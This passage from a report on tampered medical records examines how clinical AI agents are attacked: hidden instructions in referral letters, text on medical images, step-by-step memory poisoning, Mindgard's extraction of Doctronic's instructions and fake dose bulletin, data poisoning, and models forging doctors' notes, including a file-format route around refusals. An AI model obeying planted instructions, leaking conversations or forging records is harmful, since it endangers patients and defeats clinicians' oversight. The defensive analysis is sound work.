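In conventional fraud, the forger deceives the person who reads the document. The cardiologist could read the whole letter containing the hidden instruction and learn nothing false. The deception happens later, when the clinic's own software produces a summary that leaves out the blood thinner. A doctor who is wary of outside letters may be less wary of that summary.

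Anyone can see the false kidney result, but it looks ordinary, and its author can blame a typing error. An instruction in white text is invisible on the page, but a program that extracts the text will reveal it, and its author will struggle to explain why it was in a referral letter.

A convincing false finding takes some knowledge of the patient. The forger needs to know that the man's kidneys are weak and that a scan is likely, and must choose a number consistent with the rest of the chart. A hidden instruction can refer to whatever blood thinner the chart lists and leave the model to find it. Greshake and colleagues argued that injection also takes less technical skill than other attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model. The attacker does need some idea of what the agent can do, since an instruction to send out notes fails if the agent cannot send messages.

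An instruction doesn't have to mention anything specific to one patient, so the same sentence could work in thousands of letters. A false kidney result of 82 in every letter would contradict many patients' earlier tests and soon attract attention. Kaiser's alleged scheme did work on a large scale, but only with doctors' help. Repeating an instruction is also a risk for the attacker, because a hospital that finds the sentence once can search every other chart for it.

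The most important difference is that a hidden instruction can affect anything the agent is able to do, while a false statement affects only related decisions. A false kidney result, for example, can distort the choice of scan and the doses of several drugs, all of which depend on the kidneys. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of injections on the web, points out that planted text can make an agent suppress information, take unintended actions or expose private data, as well as bias its answers.

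Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Cyber Attack Risks of Medical AI Agents*, tested false information and planted instructions separately, using agents that could search the web and send email. In one test, they invented services, such as a grant scheme for families of children needing organ transplants, and mixed descriptions of them into real search results. These descriptions contained no command. In another test, they planted an instruction for the agent to email the user's earlier conversation to the attacker.

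The invented services often made answers wrong. The planted instruction exposed conversations unrelated to the search, and two of the models sent them every time. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. Llama 3.2 rarely fell for either attack, but Qiu and colleagues suspected that this was because it was too poor at following instructions, including the attacker's.

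### Is injection only fraud by a new means?

Someone responsible for fraud control at a hospital might reasonably ask whether any of this needs new defences. The case that it does not rests on four premises:

1. An injection works by misleading its reader about what to do, as a con artist's phone call does.
2. The most effective injections look like ordinary persuasion, so recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and for the same reasons.
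3. Health care already has ways to deal with lies in documents. Staff compare them with other records, confirm who sent them and have a clinician approve the result.
4. These checks work equally well when the reader is software.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* supports the comparison with con artists by defining the attack as a type of social engineering, which means manipulating someone into acting against their own or their employer's interests. The company's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly rely on such manipulation. One example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that posed as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and assured the user's AI assistant that it had full authorisation. The attack worked in half of the tests. According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming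 text as malicious or harmless usually miss attacks this well developed, because recognising them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

However, even that email was partly addressed to the assistant and included instructions on where to submit an employee's details. The attacker still relied on an instruction and used persuasion to make it more effective. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading, and the two differ in at least one important way. A receptionist who opens a persuasive letter still knows that it did not come from her manager, whereas a model has no equally firm way to tell its operator's words from a stranger's.

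The weakest premise is that existing checks work equally well for software. Comparing the letter with other records does not expose the hidden instruction, because the medical facts are true. Confirming the sender may not help either, if someone at the family doctor's practice added the instruction to a genuine letter. The cardiologist who approves the summary cannot tell from it that a drug is missing, and by then the agent may already have sent out the notes.

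OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to fool the worker sometimes, so its systems cap the refunds. Hospitals limit their staff in a similar way: a clerk who believes a forged letter still cannot prescribe opioids. These limits carry over well to agents because they do not depend on recognising the deception, but the checks that hospitals apply to documents carry over less well.

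Some tampered content is harder to place.

#### A fabricated specialist consensus

Suppose the letter says national kidney specialists have agreed that the dye is safe for everyone, when no such agreement exists. This is an unsupported clinical judgement with a false source. It contains no instruction, and it could fool a busy doctor as well as an agent.

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless treats fabricated evidence as a form of prompt injection. The researchers inserted invented guideline excerpts and meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier research) into simulated conversations with patients and credited them to reputable sources. Some models then recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to pregnant women. The researchers used code to alter the patients' messages and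 planted nothing in a medical record. Because the inserted text also contained instructions, the experiment does not show how much effect the fabricated evidence had by itself.

The fraud argument holds up well here. Any reader of the letter could expose the invented consensus by looking it up. Still, a forger could repeat it in thousands of letters, and so gain the advantage of reuse without giving the software any instructions.

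#### A visible note to "any reviewing system"

Now suppose someone has written a line in ordinary type at the bottom of the letter, asking "any reviewing system" to rank this patient above the others. Nobody has hidden anything or stated a false medical fact. The family doctor may have written it in good faith, out of frustration with automated queues.

A nurse sorting referrals would ignore a referring doctor's note asking for a patient to jump the queue, because that doctor does not set the clinic's priorities, but an AI agent might obey it. The note contains no lie for a fraud investigator to disprove and no invisible text for a search to find. The only problem is that the doctor lacks the authority to make the request, so the note is the clearest counterexample to the claim that injection is only fraud. The agent has to act on the doctor's request for an appointment and ignore the request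 to jump the queue, although the same person made both in the same letter.

#### A true statement placed to distract

The man might really be allergic to shellfish. Many people wrongly believe that this allergy rules out the dye used in CT scans, so someone who wanted to prevent the scan could list the allergy directly above the request for it. An agent with the same misconception might drop the scan.

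The statement is true, the signature is genuine and the letter contains no instruction, so neither fraud checks nor defences against injection would catch it. The clinic would have to rely on the agent or the cardiologist knowing that the allergy is irrelevant.

### How US law would class the four kinds

The three most relevant federal statutes do not mention language models, so whether they cover a planted instruction depends on how courts interpret their wording.

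Section 1035 of the federal criminal code, printed in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers false statements about health care and carries up to five years in prison. It applies to anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement, uses a document that contains one, or conceals a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device". The matter must involve a health care benefit program, such as Medicare or a private insurance plan, and the conduct must be connected with the delivery of care or payment for it.

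Section 1347 covers health care fraud, meaning schemes to defraud a health care benefit program or get its money or property by false pretences. The maximum prison sentence is 10 years, or 20 if someone suffers serious bodily injury, according to Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018).

The third statute is section 1030, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to the text on govinfo, it is a crime to knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally cause damage to a protected computer without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data or of a system. Any computer used in interstate commerce is protected, which should include a typical hospital's. The act also covers accessing a computer without authorisation to further a fraud or obtain information.

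#### False findings, judgements and labels

The false kidney result is the easiest to classify. It is a materially false entry under section 1035 if the forger knew it was false and the letter concerned insured care. Section 1347 would apply only if the forger was trying to defraud the insurer or get its money or property. Breaking into the clinic's record system to change the number would also be computer misuse, because it would impair the integrity of stored data. Sending in a forged letter is a weaker case under section 1030, since it leaves the clinic's existing data unchanged.

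A record that misstates its source also contains a false statement, even if its medical content is true. Prosecutors would have to show that the named source was material, as a cardiologist's signature on a referral to a heart clinic probably would be.

Unsupported judgements are harder to classify. A doctor who sincerely holds an unsupported opinion has not lied, but an outsider who inserts a diagnosis into the family doctor's letter has, because the outsider is falsely presenting the diagnosis as the doctor's.

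#### Embedded instructions

An instruction may not count as a "statement". The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williams v. United States* (1982). Williams, a bank president, had moved cheques between banks without the money to cover them, and prosecutors charged him under section 1014, which covers false statements to banks. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a cheque cannot be true or false because it only directs a bank to pay and makes no factual assertion. Similarly, a sentence telling software to omit a drug gives a direction without asserting a fact.

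The precedent has limits because section 1035 is broader than the law in that case. An instruction that makes an agent leave out the blood thinner looks much like concealing a material fact by a trick. An instruction to send out the notes does not fit that description, since it conceals nothing about the patient's care. Section 1347 could still apply if the instruction was part of a scheme to defraud an insurer.

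The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act seems to fit best, since it explicitly mentions commands, but prosecutors would have to prove intentional damage. An agent that obeyed an instruction to place a false order would have impaired the integrity of the clinic's data. It is less clear whether an incomplete summary would count as damage. Copying the notes leaves them intact, so prosecutors would probably turn to the rule against obtaining information through unauthorised access. They would have to argue that someone who plants a sentence in a letter has "accessed" the clinic's computer.

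Under the rule on damage, a first offender faces up to 10 years in prison if the damage changes or could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment. If the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death, the maximum is life in prison.

#### Statements that are true or openly made

The shellfish allergy would be hard to prosecute as a false statement. In *Thompson v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a misleading but true statement is not "false" under section 1014. Mayer Brown's *The Supreme Court Continues Its Recent Trend of Rejecting DOJ’s Broad Reading* (2025) quotes the Court's medical example of a doctor who truthfully tells a patient about having done a hundred of these surgeries, when 99 of those patients died.

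Section 1035 also mentions "fraudulent" statements, so the ruling does not settle how courts would read that section. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 912 Falsity* treated literally true statements as an open question, but suggests that prosecutors can often avoid that question by charging concealment of a material fact. That charge could work against a surgeon who hid 99 deaths, but it is not clear that it would work against someone who mentioned a real allergy and hid nothing.

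The visible note to "any reviewing system" would be even harder to prosecute. It contains nothing false or hidden, and a doctor who openly asks for priority probably does not intend to damage a computer.

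## How tampered material reaches an agent

Write access is the ability to put content where an agent will read it. Many people have it without breaking into anything. A patient can send a portal message, another clinic can fax a letter, and a receptionist can add a comment to an appointment. None of them can normally change a laboratory value in the hospital's database, but they may still be able to mislead an agent that reads what they wrote.

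An entry route is any channel through which a document or data field reaches an agent. Routes differ in who can use them and in what happens to the content before the agent receives it.

### Messages, letters and exchanged records

A patient needs only a portal account to put a false claim in front of an agent. Some portal messages already go to a language model, which drafts the clinician's reply. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), the model received the patient's message together with a summary of the chart. With this setup, a false claim in the message, such as that a specialist raised a dose last week, reaches the model alongside the hospital's own data. The log-in shows whose account it is, but not whether the claim is true or whether the patient is the one typing.

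A clinician normally reads the draft reply before it is sent. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), which compared drafts from Epic and two other systems for 51 messages, concluded that this review is still necessary. But a reviewer checking the reply for medical errors may have no reason to doubt a tampered dose. The most similar known fraud is medical identity theft. An impostor got a false history into Lind Weaver's chart simply by posing as her.

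Anyone with a clinic's fax number and a plausible letterhead can send it a forged letter. A clerk or a program matches the letter to a patient, usually by name and date of birth, which prevents misfiling but does not stop a forger who knows both. When the agent works for an insurer, the forger may be the clinic itself. Staff at Health Care Solutions Network forged treatment notes to support claims.

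Exchange networks vet their members, which makes them harder to join, but a member's documents can reach a chart without a clinician reading them first. The worthless documents alleged in Epic v. Health Gorilla would have travelled this way. An employee of an honest hospital can also use this route, because whatever they write in a local chart can go to another hospital that requests it.

### What staff type

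Every clinician with a log-in can write notes, and so can many other employees. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics, including some by front desk staff and social workers. An agent that searches a chart by keyword could retrieve a receptionist's comment alongside a cardiologist's assessment.

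The record software requires a log-in, restricts some fields to staff in certain jobs and logs the time of each entry, but usually nobody has to approve the wording of an ordinary note. Shipman entered backdated symptoms this way, and Kaiser doctors allegedly added late diagnoses the same way. In both cases, the doctors were authorized to open the charts.

### Images and their metadata

Scans often come from outside the hospital, on a disc or through a shared server. The imaging centre can alter the files, and so can anyone who has an unprotected disc before it is handed over. An image file also carries metadata, text fields for things like the patient's name and a description of the study. A radiologist may study the picture without reading every field.

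Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether instructions placed with medical images could make a model overlook cancer. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed malignant lesions, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides. They asked each model to describe the image and added an instruction to report the organ as healthy. They put this instruction in the text of the request, on the image itself, or on an image shown just before it. Some of the writing on the images was too small or too faint for a person to notice easily.

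| Model | Lesions missed without the instruction | Lesions missed with it | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack success rate is roughly the increase in missed lesions, so it excludes those the model would have missed anyway. Faint text worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less well on the two Claude models. Having a second model look for malicious content and correct the first model's answer did not reliably help. Telling the models to behave ethically cut the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but made no significant difference for the others. Clusmann and colleagues mention metadata as another hiding place, but did not test it.

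These models are now old, and the test used single images without the rest of the scan or a radiologist's report. The next generation did not clearly do better. *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare* (Shiroshima and Takemoto, 2025) also used 18 cases across six kinds of image. It reported that attacks succeeded 48% of the time against Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% against GPT-5 and 69% against Claude 4.1 Opus. MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, had the lowest rate, at 38%. The two studies may have worded their attacks differently, so a difference of a few percentage points between their results means little.

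Shiroshima and Takemoto also made small changes to the pixels without adding any words, so a search for hidden text would not find them. The attack worked more than 80% of the time on MedGemma when they had full access to the model's internals. When they prepared the changes on other models instead, the attack worked 44% of the time on GPT-5 and 6% on Claude 4 Sonnet.

Video is vulnerable too. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) overlaid misleading text on 100 clips of operations. When the text stayed on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four models, and from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high. An attacker would have to intercept the video between the camera and the model, which takes more than ordinary write access.

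A 2025 study found that writing on pathology images could distort a model's judgement, according to the EKFZ for Digital Health, a research centre in Dresden. A handwritten label that is accidentally wrong might therefore have the same effect as an attack.

No known fraud has used this route. The closest precedents are experiments, including the altered CT scans of Mirsky and colleagues.

### Guidelines the agent looks up

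An agent may also fetch treatment guidelines, either from a library that the hospital maintains or from the open web. Only the library's editors and vendor can change its contents, and a hospital committee may review what goes in. Anyone can publish a web page, and the only check on it may be the search engine's ranking.

A false guideline could affect every patient with the condition it covers, whereas a forged letter usually affects one. Practice Fusion's paid alerts are the clearest precedent. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) examines tampering in libraries that hold images as well as text.

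### An agent's stored memory

Some agents save information from one session, such as a user's preferences or examples of completed tasks, for use in later ones. In memory poisoning, false material gets into this saved information, and the agent may use it again long after the original document is gone.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user could do it just by asking questions. One of their targets was an agent that answered questions about hospital databases and saved earlier questions, with its reasoning, as examples to follow. All users shared this memory. The attack worked as follows:

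1. The attacker asked an ordinary question about patient A and added a false claim that A's data was now filed under patient B.
2. The agent included the claim in its reasoning, looked up patient B and saved the exchange.
3. The attacker repeated the question with less and less of the false claim, until a saved example contained an ordinary question and the wrong reasoning.
4. When someone else asked about patient A, the agent retrieved these examples and looked up patient B again.

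Dong and colleagues tested this agent and two others, one for shopping and one for general knowledge questions. Across the three, they got the false examples into memory 98.2% of the time and produced the wrong reasoning 76.8% of the time. The result for a patient would resemble medical identity theft, because the agent's answer would include another patient's drugs or diagnoses even though both charts were correct.

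The attack is much weaker against a memory that already holds genuine examples. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a health record agent running GPT-4o-mini. It succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty, but only about 7% when the memory already held six genuine examples, two of them about the patient in question. They tested only one pair of patients, so the exact figures may not hold in other cases. A hospital's agent would probably be most exposed when it is new, or when someone asks about a patient for the first time.

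The attacker does not have to be a user of the agent. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who can only plant text in material that the agent reads, such as web pages, documents and emails. Some agents save text to memory because a document includes an instruction to do so, and others because they are set up to keep anything that seems useful. An agent may also save a summary when its context fills up, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. Dash and colleagues attacked two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and succeeded about half the time on average.

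The problem persists in newer models. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted text in a single tool result and followed its effects through later tasks in office work, travel, banking and team chat. The models they tested included GPT-5.6 Luna, and all five memory systems were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. The researchers did not test medical tasks. In a clinic, the equivalent might be a referral letter stating that the clinic no longer wants weak kidney function flagged. An agent that saved this as a preference could leave the warning out of other patients' summaries.

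### Notes written by other AI systems

Anyone who talks to a system that writes notes has some influence over what the next system reads. When note-taking software drafts a note, the main check is the doctor who signs it, but a chatbot may write its note before any doctor is involved.

#### The Doctronic test

Doctronic, a New York company, runs a public medical chatbot and supplies the software for Utah's prescription renewal pilot. In January 2026, the London security company Mindgard attacked the public chatbot. The most detailed account is Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, published on March 3. Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

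The test had four main steps:

1. The testers made the chatbot behave as though the conversation had not started, and got it to recite its standing instructions, which ran to about 60 pages.
2. They pointed out that its knowledge ended in June 2024 and offered an update. This was a bulletin from an invented drug regulator that raised the standard dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, to 30 milligrams every 12 hours, three times the usual amount.
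3. They posed as a patient with chronic back pain and asked only for the standard dose.
4. They asked to see a doctor. The chatbot then wrote a SOAP note that recommended the tripled dose, for the doctor to read before the video visit.

A doctor might be suspicious of a patient who asked for three times the normal dose of an opioid, but in this note the dose looked like Doctronic's own recommendation. The chatbot's instructions indicated that a doctor would be available within 10 to 15 minutes of booking, which leaves little time to study a note.

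Doctronic also stored the note containing the false dose and added it, as medical history, to the chatbot's instructions in the same user's later chats. A user could delete the original conversation and start a new one with the false dose already in the instructions.

Mindgard used similar false bulletins to make the chatbot spread a conspiracy theory about vaccines and give directions for making methamphetamine. Mindgard did not request a prescription or interfere with a real consultation, so it did not test whether a doctor would have followed the note. Mindgard reported the flaws to Doctronic on January 23. Doctronic's support system closed the ticket two days later, and closed it again on January 29 after Mindgard wrote that the flaws remained.

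#### The replies

In Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, said that controlled substances such as OxyContin are "categorically excluded from all Doctronic programs", whatever a conversation or note contains. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, he said that the Utah system is structured differently from the chatbot that Mindgard tested. It reads the patient's medications from medical records and can only renew existing prescriptions for drugs on a list of 190. It cannot change a dose, and it checks doses against outside databases.

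Utah's Office of AI Policy also said that the flaws did not reflect the pilot. The office said it had known about such risks beforehand and had required several layers of safeguards, including physician review. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied that the company could not prove or disprove that a separate version existed.

If the pilot works as described, nobody could have used this attack to get OxyContin from it. Mindgard acknowledges that US doctors cannot prescribe the drug without seeing the patient in person. The replies are less convincing about the note. Pavelle said the unsafe text arose in a single session and did not change how the system worked for other users. That may be true, but Mindgard found that the text carried over into the same user's later sessions, and the public service was designed to send such notes to doctors.

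The pilot remained controversial for broader reasons. Utah had waived legal requirements that would otherwise prevent software from handling prescriptions, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). By July, the state's medical board wanted the pilot stopped, Constantin reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026).

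#### From conversation to record

The conversation itself was direct prompt injection, which Goh and colleagues define as a user's own prompt changing the model's behaviour. Nobody had tampered with a record yet. Once Doctronic saved the note, it became tampered material for its next reader, whether a doctor or the chatbot in a later session. It contained an unsupported clinical judgement that appeared to come from a medical service. A filter for embedded instructions could miss it, because a SOAP note should contain a recommended dose.

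### Matching known frauds to entry routes

| Entry route | Who has write access | Checks on the way | Known fraud or nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient uploads and messages | Anyone with the patient's log-in | Log-in; often a clinician's review of the reply | Medical identity theft, as in Lind Weaver's case, though in person |
| Faxed and scanned letters | Anyone with the fax number and the patient's details | Matching the letter to a patient | Forged treatment notes at Health Care Solutions Network |
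| Exchange networks | Member organisations and their staff | Vetting before an organisation joins | Worthless documents, alleged in Epic v. Health Gorilla |
| Staff free-text fields | Employees with a log-in | Log-in, limits by job, logged times | Shipman's backdated symptoms; Kaiser's alleged late diagnoses |
| Images and metadata | Imaging centres and anyone who can alter the files | Matching to a patient; a radiologist's reading of the picture | No known fraud; experiments by Mirsky and colleagues and by Clusmann and colleagues |
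| Retrieved guidelines | Library editors, vendors and web publishers | Editorial review for a library; little for the open web | Practice Fusion's paid opioid alerts |
| Stored memory | Users who share the memory; authors of documents the agent reads | Often none | No known medical fraud; experiments by Dong and colleagues |
| Notes by other AI systems | Anyone who talks to the first system | A doctor's signature or review, if there is one | No known fraud; Mindgard's test of Doctronic |

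The evidence of real fraud is strongest for routes that people have used for decades. For agent memory and AI-written notes, the evidence comes from tests, as expected for such new systems.

### How a false entry spreads

Suppose the heart clinic's agent summarises the referral letter with the false kidney result of 82. The cardiologist pastes the summary into a note, a nurse copies it into the next one, and another hospital requests the chart. That hospital's agent finds the number in three documents by different people and may treat them as three separate sources. If the clinic corrects the original letter, the copies may still contain the false result.

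Clinicians copy much of the text in their notes. In 2017, Wang and colleagues examined 23,630 hospital progress notes by 460 clinicians. In a typical note, the author had typed 18% of the text, while 46% was copied and 36% was imported from elsewhere in the record, according to the patient safety organisation ECRI. The notes came from the University of California San Francisco Medical Center, where the software could identify the source of each character, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Characterizing the source of text in electronic health record progress notes*. An agent that receives only the finished text cannot see which parts were copied.

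The Penn study found much the same on a larger scale. Half of all words repeated earlier text about the same patient, and almost half of that repeated text came from a different author. Some of it may have been shared templates. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that errors can multiply until there are too many copies to correct. They also say copying is a reasonable response to software that makes clinicians start a new document for every visit, so a ban could make important information harder to find.

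In a more recent study of an intensive care unit in Oregon, *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) found that copied text in notes by trainee doctors rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer checked the copied parts of 173 notes against orders, test reports and drug records, and found at least one error in 86% of them. Most of the errors were omissions, but 39% were statements that contradicted the other records or were out of date. Nearly half of the notes contained text by another author. These were ordinary mistakes, but copying could spread a planted statement in the same way.

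Summaries can omit information that would help a reader judge an entry. The requests to Duke's chart-search agent that Yeh and colleagues published include one for a "one-line succinct past medical history". A single line leaves little room to explain who reported each item, and a clinician who pastes it into a new note may also leave out the agent's citations.

An agent's memory can lose the source of information in a similar way. Dash and colleagues found that instructions for summarising a long session typically do not tell the model to separate trusted from untrusted material. Models also tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so an attacker can give a claim more weight by repeating it. In a medical record, clinicians may unknowingly repeat the attacker's claim themselves.

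### Poisoned training data

Tampering with a record changes what a model reads while it is working, whereas data poisoning changes what it learns by adding false examples to its training data. If a hospital finds a forged letter and removes every copy, its agent should stop using the letter. But a poisoned model can keep making the same mistake on accurate charts until its developer retrains or replaces it.

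Abtahi (2026) reviewed 41 security studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* and concluded that 100 to 500 false examples could compromise a model, often with success rates of 60% or more. The number of false examples mattered more than their share of the data, so a larger dataset did not necessarily weaken the attack. Most of these results come from laboratory tests, many using general images or text, so they do not show how often an attack on a hospital's model would succeed.

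The article also describes eight hypothetical attacks. In one, an organiser recruits 200 to 500 people to visit a health system's clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted medical histories. Note-taking software records what they say. The health system later trains its clinical models on those notes, and the models learn a false pattern, such as that certain heart symptoms are harmless. At $100 to $400 a person, recruitment would cost between $20,000 and $200,000.

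Abtahi gives this scenario low confidence and notes that it has no precedent. In an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi described it as "hypothetical threat modelling, not a documented incident". The scenario depends on the health system training its models on these notes without catching the pattern.

The staged visits put false information into medical records the same way a patient who lies to a doctor does, but they would harm different people. The false histories are only in the recruits' own charts, which an agent reading another patient's chart would normally never see, so they could affect other patients only after a model had learned from them.

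## Who would tamper with a record, and what they would gain

A patient who wants a week off work and a company that bills Medicare for invented treatment may both forge a doctor's letter. They differ in how much they know about the chart, how many letters they can send and what happens if someone catches them.

### The attackers

| Attacker | Aim | Access | Knowledge | Exposure to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
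| Patients | Drugs, sick leave, disability benefits | Portal messages, uploads, what they tell a clinician | Their own history; little about the software | Often just a refusal, but their name is on the chart |
| Providers | Payment, or cover for an error | Notes, letters and claims | Medicine and insurers' rules | Repayment, loss of licence, prison |
| Insurers and their contractors | Higher payments for members, fewer approved treatments | Instructions to the reviewing software; queries to doctors | Their own rules and software | Settlements, appeals, action by regulators |
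| Drug and device sellers | More sales | Sponsored alerts, guidelines, web pages | The product and how doctors choose it | Mostly fines and settlements |
| Data brokers | Records to sell | Exchange networks | How networks vet their members | Lawsuits, loss of network access |
| Insiders with a grudge | Harm to an employer, colleague or patient | A staff log-in | Local software and habits | High, because the log names them |
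| Outside criminals | Money from false claims or stolen data | Faxes, stolen log-ins, sham clinics | Stolen patient data; little about any one hospital | Low if they work from abroad |

*The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud* (Amador Medina, Gong and colleagues, 2026) attributes the large majority of documented fraud losses to providers and organised criminals. Providers can easily reach an agent because writing in the chart is part of their job. Criminals have to work harder, but stolen data helps them. The 2024 breach at Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, exposed information on 192.7 million people. A forger with that data could put a real name, date of birth and medical history in a letter.

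Insurers have two opposite motives. A Medicare Advantage insurer earns more when a patient looks sicker, which was the alleged reason for Kaiser's added diagnoses. When the same insurer decides whether to pay for a treatment, it saves money if the patient seems not to need it. It can get that result without tampering with the chart, because it controls the instructions given to the software that reads the request.

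Sellers want more prescriptions and procedures, as in the Practice Fusion case. Agents may be especially vulnerable to tampering for this purpose. In tests of medical agents, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that cost-inflating manipulations worked best, since each extra step could look clinically reasonable by itself.

Data brokers may not care what an agent does with a planted document. If the allegations in Epic v. Health Gorilla are true, the worthless documents were only a cover for taking records, and any effect on a patient's care would be incidental. Insiders with a grudge have excellent access, but they are the most speculative group because none of the documented cases involves an employee who falsified a chart out of resentment.

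### A simple formula for expected gain

An attacker's expected gain is roughly

n(pG − c − qL)

where n is the number of attempts, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, G the gain from a success, c the cost of an attempt, q the chance that an attempt gets the attacker caught, and L the loss if that happens. G does not have to be income. For a doctor who hides a fatal mistake, it is the value of keeping a licence or staying out of prison.

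Suppose a forger invents a specialist, sends letters to an insurer in the specialist's name, and keeps $1,000 each time the insurer pays. The $1,000 figure is made up for illustration.

| Term | Letter read by a clerk | Letter read by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (n) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success (p) | 30% | 30% |
| Gain (G) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost (c) | $60 | $5 |
| Chance of being caught (q) | 2% | 2% |
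| Loss if caught (L) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected gain per letter | $300 − $60 − $200 = $40 | $300 − $5 − $200 = $95 |
| Expected gain in total | $400 | $95,000 |

The forger lowers the cost by using a language model to write the letters, which would also help against a clerk. Ten of these cheap letters to a clerk would bring in $950. The rest of the difference comes from the number of attempts. A clerk who opened much the same letter ten times in a week would probably remember it, but an agent that starts each task with an empty context would not.

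The table gives both readers the same chance of being fooled, p, so it shows only the effects of cost and volume. In practice, automation could also change p. A forger who can use the same model can test wording in private, and wording that fools one hospital's agent may fool every hospital that bought the product. G could also rise if the letter contains an embedded instruction and the agent has powerful tools. L stays about the same, because a court punishes the forger whichever reader was the target.

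The weak point in the forger's plan is q, the chance of being caught on any one letter. The formula treats each letter separately, but a forger who sends many will almost certainly be caught at least once. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ for n letters. If q is 2%, it is 18% for ten letters, 87% for a hundred and practically 100% for a thousand.

If the letters share a sentence, a letterhead or a bank account, an investigator who finds one letter can search for the rest, which raises q for all of them. In this example, the agent scheme breaks even at a q of 2.95%. At 3%, the forger loses $5 on each letter, or $5,000 in total. A language model can easily vary the wording, but the forger still needs an account to receive the money. A forger abroad who is beyond the reach of any court has much less to fear, so the insurer's best defence is to notice the pattern before it pays.

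Some real schemes already operate at this scale. In August 2025, the Justice Department announced a case against Troy Health, which had used an AI platform to enrol more than 300 Medicare patients in one day without their knowledge, according to Amador Medina and colleagues. *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026) describes charges that two marketing executives used AI to fake recordings of patients agreeing to receive products. The recordings allegedly supported about $703 million in false Medicare claims. Neither case involved fooling an agent that reads medical records.

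### What it costs to alter a doctor's note

Forging a medical document used to take some knowledge of medical language and some skill with an image editor. In *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails*, Yadav and Yadav (2026) of Pennsylvania State University tested whether commercial models would forge doctors' excuse notes, which people give to an employer or a university to explain an absence.

The researchers took ten templates from the web and prepared each as an image, a PDF and plain text. They then asked three models to change one detail at a time, such as the patient's name, the date or the diagnosis. The requests were short, with no attempt to trick the model, and half of them called the document a doctor's note. Each model received 2,100 requests.

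| Model | Images refused | PDFs refused | Plain text refused | All requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-image-1.5 | 0% | 6.7% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 91.1% | 7.0% | 66.0% |

Claude's refusals depended mostly on the file format. If Claude rejected an image of a record, a forger could paste in the text instead and then put the edited version back into a template.

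GPT-image-1.5 made the requested change correctly in 94.7% of images, but it also changed something else in about a third of them. Gemini 2.5 got only 36.6% of the image edits right. A forger would have to check the results and retry the bad ones, but this is still quicker than learning to use an image editor.

Yadav and Yadav then recruited 123 people to judge notes as if they were teaching assistants checking students' excuses, and kept the 116 who passed an attention check. These raters accepted 223 of 348 altered notes, or 64%. The study's figures imply that they accepted 196 of 348 unaltered ones, or 56%, so they did slightly worse than chance at telling the two apart.

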